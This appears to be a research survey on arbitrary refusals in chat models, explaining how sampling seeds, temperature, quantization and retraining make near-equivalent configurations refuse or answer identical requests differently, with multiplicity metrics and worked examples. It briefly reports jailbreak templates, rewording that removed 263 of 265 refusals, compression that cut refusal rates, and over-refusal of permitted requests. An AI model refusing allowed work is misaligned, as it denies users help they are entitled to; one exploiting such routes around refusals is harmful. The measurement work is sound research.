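# Arbitrary refusals: when nearly equivalent AI configurations answer the same request differently

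## Refusals, configurations and what "nearly equivalent" means

A refusal is a response in which an AI model declines to give the help a user asked for. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions that could get people hurt, and to answer the rest. For requests near the boundary, the outcome can depend on factors unrelated to the request, such as a random number drawn while the model writes, the other traffic on the server, or whether a compressed copy of the model is running in place of the original. Such a refusal is arbitrary because another way of running the system that does about as well on the usual tests would have produced an answer.

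Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to pick the one advertising agency now in business that is "most complacent about problems it has known about for years". Jordan asked four times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same standing instructions and the provider's default settings. Two other models, acting as judges, labelled three of the replies as refusals and the fourth as something else. Anyone who had asked only once and received a refusal could reasonably have concluded that Opus 5 does not answer such questions.

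Jordan also took harmless prompts that six commercial models had refused and repeated each prompt four more times. The share of prompts that got both a refusal and an answer ranged from 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Opus 5 at 10.1%. These figures are rough because they depend on how one counts replies that the judges disagreed about. Under the most permissive rule, every model's share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%.

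### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and produces most of its refusals.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a compact version of safety training. They started from base models with up to one billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They first fine-tuned these models on example conversations with safety data mixed in. Then they applied direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. This procedure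 leaves a tendency, which can be weak, to open certain replies with words of refusal. The tendency is spread across the weights rather than written down as a list of forbidden topics.

For a long time, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call this a refusal boundary and describe it as brittle when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a party or building a bomb. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a training method that focuses on making the output safe rather than judging the user, so the model can answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous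 detail.

Some providers also run a separate safety classifier that inspects the request and can stop it. Jordan distinguishes three layers: this input classifier, the refusal that the model writes, and a filter on the finished output. On a screen of 7,664 prompts, the classifier in front of Opus 5 stopped 794 and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals a user would attribute to Opus 5 came from the classifier. The smaller Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no classifier blocks. The re-asking figures above cover only refusals that the model wrote, so they don't measure how stable the classifiers are.

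### What counts as a refusal

Between a refusal and a full answer lies partial compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines it as general, non-actionable information related to the request, with no specific guidance and no open statement of refusal. Researchers file such replies in different places:

- *WildGuard* (2024), the source of a labelling model that Chang and colleagues still use as their judge, counts a reply as a refusal if it helps with some parts of a request and declines others.
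- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts partial compliance as compliance if the reply includes harmful details.
- *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports the categories separately: the models in that study complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%.

How a study labels partial answers changes how much conflict it finds, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the labelling rule. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 combinations of settings each, and had a judge label every reply as refuse, partial or comply. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Counting the partial answers as refusals gives a fairly consistent 17 refusals to 3 compliant replies, while counting them as compliance gives an even split of 10 to 10. Across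 the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once with three labels, 17.8% with partial answers merged into compliance, and 11.4% with partial answers merged into refusal.

Over-refusal differs from flipping. *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts a definition used by several developers, under which a model over-refuses when it withholds a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one exists. A typical borderline case is a small shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Calling the refusal a mistake requires a policy that allows the request. Some developers publish their policies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Where the policy is vague, as it may well be on complacent advertising agencies, people can agree that a refusal flipped but disagree about whether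 it was an over-refusal.

### The parts of a configuration

A configuration is the full combination of trained weights, numerical precision, sampling settings, and serving software and hardware used to produce an answer.

The weights depend on the training data, the training method and chance. A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Chang and colleagues distinguish the pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, from the post-training seed, which in their set-up sets only the order of the examples.

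A finished model brings in chance of another kind each time it answers. At every step it gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The sampling seed fixes these draws. The temperature T controls how random they are, by dividing the scores z before the conversion:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose the model has only two possible first words, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal word scores half a point higher. The model starts to refuse about 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 84% of the time at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the model starts to refuse every time. Since the opening words strongly influence the rest of the reply, one early random draw can decide whether the model refuses. Greedy decoding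 removes that draw, but replies can still vary because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which token scores highest.

Precision matters because many operators quantize their models, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. The serving software processes requests from different users together in batches. The table gives examples of each part, mostly from Larsen's set-up, and shows what outsiders can usually see when a company hosts the model.

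| Part | Example | User of a chat app | Developer who pays for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | a product name | a model identifier |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit original or 4-bit copy | hidden | usually hidden |
| Temperature | 0.7 | hidden | often adjustable |
| Sampling seed | 42 | hidden | adjustable on some services |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.6.3 | hidden | hidden |
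| Hardware | NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | hidden | hidden |
| Batch size | 32 | hidden | hidden |

Even a model's identifier may not specify a fixed version. Of the nine commercial models that Jordan tested, only GPT-5 mini had a name tied to a fixed snapshot, so a later rerun on the other eight would test whatever the provider was then serving under those names. The provider can in principle see every row. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can too, although they may not know the training seeds.

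### Equivalent by which measure

The underlying problem predates chat models. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well and yet explain it differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) shifted attention from explanations to decisions. It defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same individual cases.

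Their smallest example shows how this can happen with four simple classifiers and 100 data points in four groups of 25. Each classifier gets three groups right and one wrong, so all four score 75%. Each fails on a different group, so any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points. Marx and colleagues found the same thing in a real dataset, ProPublica's COMPAS data on criminal reoffending. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice among competing models affected the predictions for 44% of people.

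Whoever compares the models decides what "almost equally well" means. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) makes this choice explicit through a list of performance measures and a tolerance ε for each. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if their difference on every measure stays within its tolerance. Two models can each be close to a third without being close to each other. If the tolerance is one percentage point, a model scoring 81 is close to models scoring 80 and 82, but those two differ by two points. It therefore helps to fix one reference model and compare the others with it.

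Applying this to chat models stretches the original idea, because the comparison is now between whole configurations, which may share the same weights. Two sampling seeds are equivalent by construction, since both draw from the same distribution and neither can be better on average. The equivalence of a compressed copy to the original has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

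Similar general accuracy is weak evidence that two configurations refuse the same requests, since tests of knowledge and reasoning contain few requests that a model might decline. Similar text quality can mislead. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared versions of six open models, the largest in the 7-billion-parameter class, at different levels of compression. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, quality stayed within two percentage points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. One compressed version of phi-2 gained 3 points on BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, while its refusal rate fell by 55 points.

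The total refusal rate doesn't show whether two configurations refuse the same requests, so finding conflicts requires comparing their responses request by request. If two configurations each refuse 100 of 1,000 requests, they may refuse the same 100, or they may refuse two separate hundreds and conflict on 200. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused in 83.1% of its responses overall, yet 32% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

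### Arbitrary and wrong

Whether a decision is arbitrary is a separate question from whether it is correct. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, draw this distinction for factual questions. They gave two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, and both made the same error. When they shuffled the options, the base version kept changing its answer, while the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A standard test scores both as one mistake, so it doesn't distinguish the base version's guessing from the instruction-tuned version's consistent error.

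Ganesh and colleagues classify correct answers that depend on the prompt's layout as randomness, together with unstable wrong answers. On two well-known benchmarks, 15–20% of answers were consistently correct, while ordinary accuracy was 25–30%.

The distinction carries over to refusals. Suppose the policy allows the shop owner's question about shoplifting. A configuration that refuses it on every run is over-refusing, but not arbitrarily. One that answers in six runs out of ten is right by luck in those six, and an evaluator who samples once may well record a success. A model that complies with a dangerous request on every run is also wrong without being arbitrary. An evaluator needs the policy to show that a refusal is wrong, but can show that it is arbitrary only by comparing it with other runs or configurations, which doesn't require a view about the correct answer.

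Differing answers alone do not make a decision arbitrary either. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi sort a developer's choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effect; conventional ones, which follow habit or convenience; and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed, their standard example. If a provider retrains a model under a stricter policy and it begins to refuse a request, the change has a reason that a change caused by a new seed lacks. Most real choices mix the three. An operator who compresses a model, for example, means to save memory but usually has not considered which requests the model will start or stop refusing. Whether an arbitrary refusal also wrongs the person who receives it is a moral question that the measurements do not settle.

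### Changed configurations and reworded requests

In a configuration flip, the request stays the same, character for character. This differs from getting past a refusal by rephrasing, as users often do, because even a faithful paraphrase changes the model's input. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the refusal disappeared in 263 cases. A different response was to be expected because the rewritten requests asked for something else.

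The borderline case is the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that many products place ahead of whatever the user types and that the user normally never sees. Ganesh (2025), in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, uses the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts to one fixed model yield similar overall performance but different individual outputs. Earlier research on prompt sensitivity had mostly looked for wordings that raise accuracy, rather than comparing wordings that perform about equally well. When Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi shuffled the answer options on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat stayed close to 35%, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions.

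That result comes from multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare answers directly. Free-form replies need a judge, which adds errors, so the figure does not transfer to refusals. Users can see neither a reworded system prompt nor a new sampling seed, but a system prompt contains instructions, and the developer may have changed them to change the refusals. A conflict between two system prompts therefore resembles a conflict between configurations only when both prompts contain instructions for the same behaviour.

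## How conflicting refusals are measured

The simplest way to measure conflicting refusals is to send two configurations the same requests, label each reply and calculate the share of requests on which the labels differ. Engineers who update deployed models call this share churn, and it can be much larger than the change in accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. If the new model is right in every case where the old one was, 1% of decisions change. If the two models never fail on the same case, 19% change.

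An operator usually has more than one alternative, such as a different training seed, a different level of compression, or another sample from the same model. Research on predictive multiplicity offers measures for a whole set of alternatives, which first require a rule for what to include in the set.

### Which models compete

Marx and colleagues take a reference model h₀, normally the one that an operator would deploy, and a tolerance ε. The competing models are all those whose error rate is at most ε higher:

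S = { h : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }

For refusals, an error means helping with a request that the policy forbids or refusing one that it allows.

A tolerance of zero would keep only models that do at least as well as h₀ on the data. Marx and colleagues usually prefer a positive tolerance, because a model that does slightly worse on the data may do better in use. They suggest making the tolerance wide enough that the set probably contains the model that will perform best after deployment. An evaluator can judge this width from a confidence interval. If a configuration decides 80% of 1,000 requests correctly, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either side, so the evaluator has no good reason from this test to exclude a rival at 79%.

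Studies define the tolerance differently, so a "1% tolerance" means little without its formula. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers that flag toxic text, admits any model with at most (1 + ε) times the reference model's error. If the reference model errs 20% of the time and ε is 0.01, this rule admits error rates up to 20.2%, while the rule from Marx and colleagues admits rates up to 21%.

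### Four ways to count conflicts

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the test requests, h(x) is the label of model h's reply to x, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Ambiguity is the share of requests on which at least one competing model disagrees with the reference:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity is the share of requests whose outcome depends on which model the operator happened to pick. As Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) point out in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, it is also the share that would go to a person if the operator handed over all of these requests.

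Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that a single replacement could change:

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity can count changes from a different model for each request, whereas discrepancy counts only the changes from a single model, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

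The arbitrariness rate drops the reference and counts the requests on which any two competing models disagree:

arbitrariness rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[some h and h′ in S have h(xᵢ) ≠ h′(xᵢ)]

If the reference belongs to the set, this measure equals ambiguity, because two models that disagree cannot both agree with the reference. The two measures can differ when the reference is outside the set, for example when it is a downloaded model and all the others are fresh retrainings. Gomez and colleagues call this measure arbitrariness, while Watson-Daniels and colleagues call it empirical ambiguity.

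Pairwise disagreement describes a single request x. It is the share of pairs, among M competing models, that disagree on it:

pairwise disagreement(x) = (1 / (M(M−1))) Σ over h ≠ h′ of 1[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]

Pairwise disagreement, averaged over all requests, is the chance that two randomly chosen competing models disagree on a randomly chosen request. Ambiguity and the arbitrariness rate count a request in full even if only one model in fifty differs from the rest. Pairwise disagreement on that request would be 4%, compared with 51% for a request that splits the fifty models in half.

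### Ten requests and three configurations

Suppose configurations A, B and C each receive the same ten requests. The policy requires them to refuse the five harmful requests and answer the five benign ones. All three follow the policy on requests 1 to 6, and each makes two errors on the remaining four.

| Request | Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 3 refusals, 3 answers | correct | correct | correct |
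| 7 (harmful) | refuse | answers | answers | refuses |
| 8 (benign) | answer | refuses | answers | refuses |
| 9 (benign) | answer | answers | refuses | answers |
| 10 (harmful) | refuse | refuses | refuses | answers |

Each configuration is 80% accurate and refuses five of the ten requests, so accuracy and refusal rate don't distinguish them. With A as the reference, B differs on requests 8 and 9, and C differs on requests 7 and 10. B or C disagrees with A on four requests in total, so ambiguity is 40%. The most decisions that either one changes is two, so discrepancy is 20%. The arbitrariness rate is also 40%, the same as ambiguity, because A is in the set. A and B disagree on two requests, A and C on two, and B and C on four. That makes eight disagreements in 30 comparisons, for a mean pairwise disagreement of 26.7%.

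Discrepancy depends on the choice of reference. With B as the reference, it rises to 40%, because B and C conflict on all four disputed requests. The other three figures do not change.

None of the four measures distinguishes changes on harmful requests from changes on benign ones. Moving from A to B changes the decisions on two benign requests, so one user gets an answer that A would have withheld and another loses one. Moving from A to C changes the decisions on two harmful requests, because C refuses request 7, which A helps with, and helps with request 10, which A refuses. Both moves count as 20%. To show the difference, an evaluator has to report harmful and benign requests separately.

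The figures also depend on which other requests the test includes. If the evaluator adds 90 everyday requests that all three configurations answer, the same four conflicts give an ambiguity of 4%.

Measures of conflicting refusals don't count errors that every configuration makes. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) gives a reason to leave them out. It attributes the errors that all good models share to noise in the data, and treats disagreement between equally accurate models as a sign of model uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. This reasoning holds only if the family of models is flexible enough for the task. That assumption is doubtful for chat configurations that share weights or safety data, because a gap in their common training can lead all of them to the same mistake.

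### A limit on discrepancy

Marx and colleagues prove that the reference model's accuracy limits how much a single replacement can change:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(h₀) + ε

When two models label the same request differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two models' combined errors. The reference model's error rate is error(h₀) and a competitor's is at most error(h₀) + ε, so their rate of disagreement is at most 2 error(h₀) + ε. Marx and colleagues make the same argument geometrically, using a triangle whose corners are the correct labels and the two models' predictions.

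In the example, the bound is 2 × 20% + 0 = 40%. B and C reach it because they never err on the same request. A and B both err on request 7, so they disagree on only 20% of requests.

A more accurate reference leaves less room for conflict, but this is of limited help with refusals. The bound applies to one replacement at a time, and ambiguity can far exceed it. The four classifiers of Marx and colleagues are each 75% accurate, which gives a bound of 50%, but their ambiguity is 100%. Calculating the bound also requires the error rate of the refusal decisions themselves rather than a score on a general test.

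### Why researchers sample the set

For simple models, Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity exactly. For each person in the data, a solver looks for the most accurate classifier that gives this person the opposite prediction. If that classifier's error is within the tolerance, the person counts towards ambiguity. They did this for linear classifiers with about twenty input features and allowed up to six hours of computing per dataset for each measure. Listing every competing model is generally intractable even in ordinary prediction tasks, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). The paper sorts existing methods into those that list all the competing models, those that sample from them and those that search for models with a desired property.

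For a language model with billions of weights, ambiguity over the complete set would not be informative. On a test of 1,000 requests with a tolerance of one percentage point, a model that differs from the reference on one request belongs to the set, because its error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher. Further training could almost certainly change any single decision without changing the others, so ambiguity would be close to 100% for every language model. It is more useful to measure conflict among the models that a developer might actually have produced.

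Gomez and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning procedure with different training seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They discarded every model outside the tolerance and compared the rest, which were 35 of 40 models for one toxicity classifier and 16 of 20 for another. The process took hundreds of hours of GPU time. Discarding those models makes this a study of multiplicity, because ordinary prediction uncertainty, as Ganesh and colleagues explain, averages over all possible models, including ones that nobody would deploy.

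A sample of models can show that conflict exists but cannot rule it out. Marx and colleagues also measured the COMPAS data with a pool of 1,100 logistic regression models and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, when the exact values were 44% and 17%. The models in the pool differed only in two penalty settings. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. On employment data, ambiguity levelled off after a small number of models, and in another comparison a small set came close to the figure for about two million. This held when the models varied in both training data and parameters. Variety seems to matter more than number, which is a reason for caution about reruns that change only the seed.

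The number of models compared still matters, because adding models to a set can raise ambiguity, discrepancy and the arbitrariness rate but never lower them. If each retraining has a 5% chance of producing a model that departs from the usual outcome on a given request, a sample of 16 models has a 56% chance of containing a conflict on that request, and a sample of 35 has an 83% chance.

### One model that samples its answers

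The same arithmetic applies to a single model that draws its answers at random, with each draw in the place of a competing model. No tolerance is necessary here. Suppose that the model refuses a request with probability p, that its draws are independent, and that every reply is either a refusal or an answer. Two draws disagree if the first is a refusal and the second an answer, or the other way round:

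P(two draws disagree) = p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p)

All n draws are refusals with probability p^n, and all are answers with probability (1−p)^n. In every other case the request flips at least once:

P(n draws are not unanimous) = 1 − p^n − (1−p)^n

The flip rate that Larsen and others report is the share of requests with at least one differing label, so it follows the formula for n draws. The table shows how quickly the chance of recording a flip grows as n increases.

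| Chance of refusal, p | 2 draws | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 22.6% | 64.2% |
| 0.80 | 32.0% | 67.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 93.8% | almost 100% |

A model that refuses a request 19 times out of 20 will show a flip in 9.5% of tests with two draws and in about 64% of tests with twenty. Flip rates from different numbers of draws are therefore not comparable. The rate keeps rising with more draws, because unrestricted sampling at a temperature above zero gives every possible token some probability. With enough draws, nearly every request would flip.

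The problem arises even within one study. Larsen's flip rates for a single temperature use five draws per request, while the overall rates pool twenty draws from four temperatures. Jordan's re-asking figures use four repeats after a first refusal.

Pairwise disagreement avoids this. If k of n draws are refusals, the estimate is

2k(n−k) / (n(n−1))

and its expected value is 2p(1−p) for any n. Extra draws make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. Nineteen refusals in twenty draws, for example, give 10%. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* takes a similar route in work on fair classification: *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) derives a per-case measure called self-consistency from the variance between different models' predictions. For a yes-or-no decision this variance is p(1−p), half the chance that two draws disagree.

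### The Safety Stability Index

Larsen also scores each request by the share of draws that give its most common label:

SSI = (number of draws with the most common label) / (total number of draws)

With three labels (refuse, partial, comply), the Safety Stability Index ranges from 1/3 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 draws agree, and describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

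The index separates mild instability from severe instability. A request scores 0.95 if one of twenty answers differs from the rest and 0.5 if the answers split ten to ten, whereas the flip rate counts both requests equally. The index doesn't record which labels the answers received, so nineteen refusals and one full answer score the same as nineteen full answers and one refusal. Twelve refusals score 0.6 whether the other eight replies were cautious partial answers or complete instructions.

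Whether a request counts as unstable can depend on the labelling rule. Larsen's request for a copyrighted passage has an index of 0.50 when responses are sorted into three labels. If partial answers are counted as refusals, the index rises to 0.85 and the request no longer counts as unstable.

The index comes out too high when there are few draws. For a request that a model refuses exactly half the time, the true share of the most common label is 0.50, but the expected index is 0.59 with twenty draws and 0.69 with five. When draws from different settings are pooled, an index of 0.5 could come from a model that gives mixed answers at every temperature or from one that always refuses at temperatures 0 and 0.3 and always complies at 0.7 and 1.0. Larsen therefore also computes the index within each temperature.

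### Correlating refusal rates

Chang and colleagues, whose models have at most one billion parameters, instead measure whether two models fail on the same requests. They sample 20 responses to each prompt from each model, exclude incoherent ones and compute the non-refusal rate among the rest. They then calculate the correlation r between two models' non-refusal rates across all prompts. Refusal rates would give the same r, since each is one minus the non-refusal rate.

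Because each rate comes from only 20 responses, chance alone would keep two identical models from correlating perfectly. To find out how much noise there is, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and correlate the rates from the two halves. Each half has only ten responses, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula to convert this half-sample correlation into the reliability ρ of the full twenty:

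ρ = 2 × r(half) / (1 + r(half))

The corrected correlation between models A and B is then

r(corrected) = r / √(ρ(A) × ρ(B))

If the halves correlate at 0.80 in both models, each model's reliability is 0.89. Correction then raises a raw correlation between the models from 0.80 to 0.90, or from 0.89 to 1. A corrected correlation of 1 means the two models' rates correlate as strongly as two sets of draws from the same model would.

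A correlation between two models' refusal rates does not show whether one model refuses more often overall. Suppose one model refuses three requests 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and another refuses them 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The correlation is perfect, although the second model refuses every request more often. Chang and colleagues analyse separately how often models fail and which prompts they fail on.

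The choice of prompts also affects the correlation between models. Nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks, so any two models' results correlate to some degree. One part of the test combines 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. For that part, Chang and colleagues estimate the separate effects of request and template, subtract both, and compare the models on what remains.

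### Variation within one model and between models

When two configurations both sample their answers, some of the conflict between them is randomness that each would show on its own. Suppose A refuses a request with probability p and B refuses it with probability q. One draw from each disagrees with probability

p(1−q) + q(1−p) = p(1−p) + q(1−q) + (p−q)²

If configurations A and B refuse a request with probabilities p and q, single draws from the two disagree with probability p(1−p) + q(1−q) + (p−q)². The first two terms add up to the average of the rates at which A and B each disagree with themselves. Only (p−q)² comes from the difference between them. If an original model refuses a request 90% of the time and its compressed copy refuses it 60% of the time, single draws from the two disagree 42% of the time. Of this, 33 percentage points come from sampling noise and 9 come from compression.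 Two identical configurations that refuse 70% of the time would also disagree on 42% of draws. A study that compares two configurations at a temperature above zero therefore needs a baseline for how often each one disagrees with itself.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out this kind of separation for test scores in general. Applied to refusals, with pᵢ as the refusal probability for request i and p̄ as the average, it reads

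p̄(1−p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)

If pᵢ is the probability that a model refuses request i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the sum of (pᵢ − p̄)² measures variation between requests, and the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures variation between answers to the same request. A model that always refuses half the requests and never refuses the others has a refusal rate of 50%, as does a model that refuses every request half the time. All the variation in the first model is between requests, while all the variation in the second is between answers to the same request. An evaluator cannot tell the two models apart from one sampled answer per request.

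Several draws per request make the separation possible, but a small number exaggerates the gap between configurations. If two identical configurations each refuse a request half the time and the evaluator takes five draws from each, the expected squared difference between the measured rates is 0.10, although the true difference is zero. More requests don't cure this, because the error points the same way on every request. Wang subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise, which for K draws from each configuration gives

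(p−q)² ≈ (p̂−q̂)² − (p̂(1−p̂) + q̂(1−q̂)) / (K−1)

where p̂ and q̂ are the measured rates. In Wang's check on a mathematics benchmark with five draws per question, estimates without the correction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 data points. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no label.

An evaluator who selects the most extreme requests faces a similar bias, since some of them are extreme only by chance. Chang and colleagues deal with this by using half of a model's responses to choose the prompts that break it most often and the other half to measure how often those prompts break it.

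Wang warns that a fixed sampling seed works only on exactly the same model, so giving two configurations the same seed is not a reliable shortcut. When the weights differ, the probabilities also differ, and the same random number can select a different word.

The other shortcut is temperature 0, which removes the random draw but can hide large shifts. If the first word alone decides between refusing and answering, a configuration whose chance of refusing falls from 95% to 55% still refuses every time at temperature 0, while a fall from 51% to 49% flips the decision. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe the same loss of information in risk prediction, where two models of similar quality made identical yes-or-no decisions but put one case's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. Their versions of ambiguity and discrepancy count a conflict when two probabilities differ by at least a chosen threshold δ. An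 evaluator could apply this rule to refusal rates from repeated draws, for instance by counting every gap of 20 points or more after allowing for sampling noise.

Measuring the effect of training randomness requires retraining the model several times. The randomness in generating answers is independent from one request to the next, so a test of 1,000 requests samples it 1,000 times. But a training seed affects all of a model's answers, so three retrained models provide only three observations of training randomness, however long the test is. Gomez and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling the test texts, so the intervals account for the choice of texts but not the choice of seeds.

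Chang and colleagues separate the sources of disagreement by comparing pairs of models that have less and less in common. Some pairs share a pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed. Others share the training data but come from different pretraining runs, and others differ in the data as well. The researchers collect 20 responses per prompt, apply the noise correction, and use the drop in correlation from one kind of pair to the next to estimate how much disagreement each further difference in training adds.

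## Random sampling: one model, two answers

The serving software draws each token of a reply at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's scores and the temperature. The same request always produces the same scores for the first token, apart from small differences in hardware arithmetic, so at a fixed temperature only the draw can differ.

A model that begins its reply with an apology will most probably refuse, and one that begins with "Here are" will most probably help. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that refusal openings can be very uniform. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the harmful requests in one test set, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

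### When a draw can change the outcome

Suppose again that only two first words are possible, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer. The table compares three requests in which the refusal word is ahead by different margins. In each cell, the first figure is the chance that a single reply is a refusal, and the second is the chance that five replies to the same request include both a refusal and an answer.

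| Lead of the refusal word | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 66%; 87% | 57%; 92% | 55%; 93% |
| 2 points | 99.9%; 0.6% | 95%; 24% | 88%; 47% |
| 6 points | almost 100%; almost 0% | 99.98%; 0.1% | 99.8%; 1.2% |

At temperature 0, the model refuses all three requests every time. At any temperature above 0, the near-even request gets conflicting replies in most sets of five, while the lopsided one hardly ever does. Temperature matters most for the request in between, where increasing it from 0.3 to 1.0 raises the chance of a conflict from under 1% to nearly 50%.

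A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and several of them can begin a refusal, so the chance of a refusal depends on their combined probability. Many operators also discard the less probable tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. Qwen2.5-7B's default p is 0.8, so a refusal word with a probability of 88% would be the only candidate left, and the 47% in the table would drop to zero. Two services that run the same model at the same temperature can therefore have quite different flip rates.

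The decision can also take more than one token. For requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that 43% of replies at temperature 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. That is roughly 13% per token if the chance is the same at each step. About half of these replies switched to a different wording of refusal, and the rest didn't begin like any refusal on the researchers' list.

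For most requests, random sampling has little effect on whether a model refuses, because much of the tendency to refuse is already present before the model draws its first token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the last token of the request, whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. Given one request that the model refuses and one that it doesn't, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time on all seven models in the study.

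### Four models, twenty replies per request

Larsen measured how many requests a model might either refuse or answer, depending on the random draw. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful requests, 491 from the public test set AdvBench and 385 from another called HarmBench. None of the requests included the added text that people use to get round refusals. Each model answered every request with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies in total. Larsen used no system prompt and did not exclude improbable tokens from sampling. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as refuse, partial or comply.

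The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label, according to the study's October 2026 revision. Each temperature column is based on five replies per request, and the "all 20" column combines the four temperatures.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 replies | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
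| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

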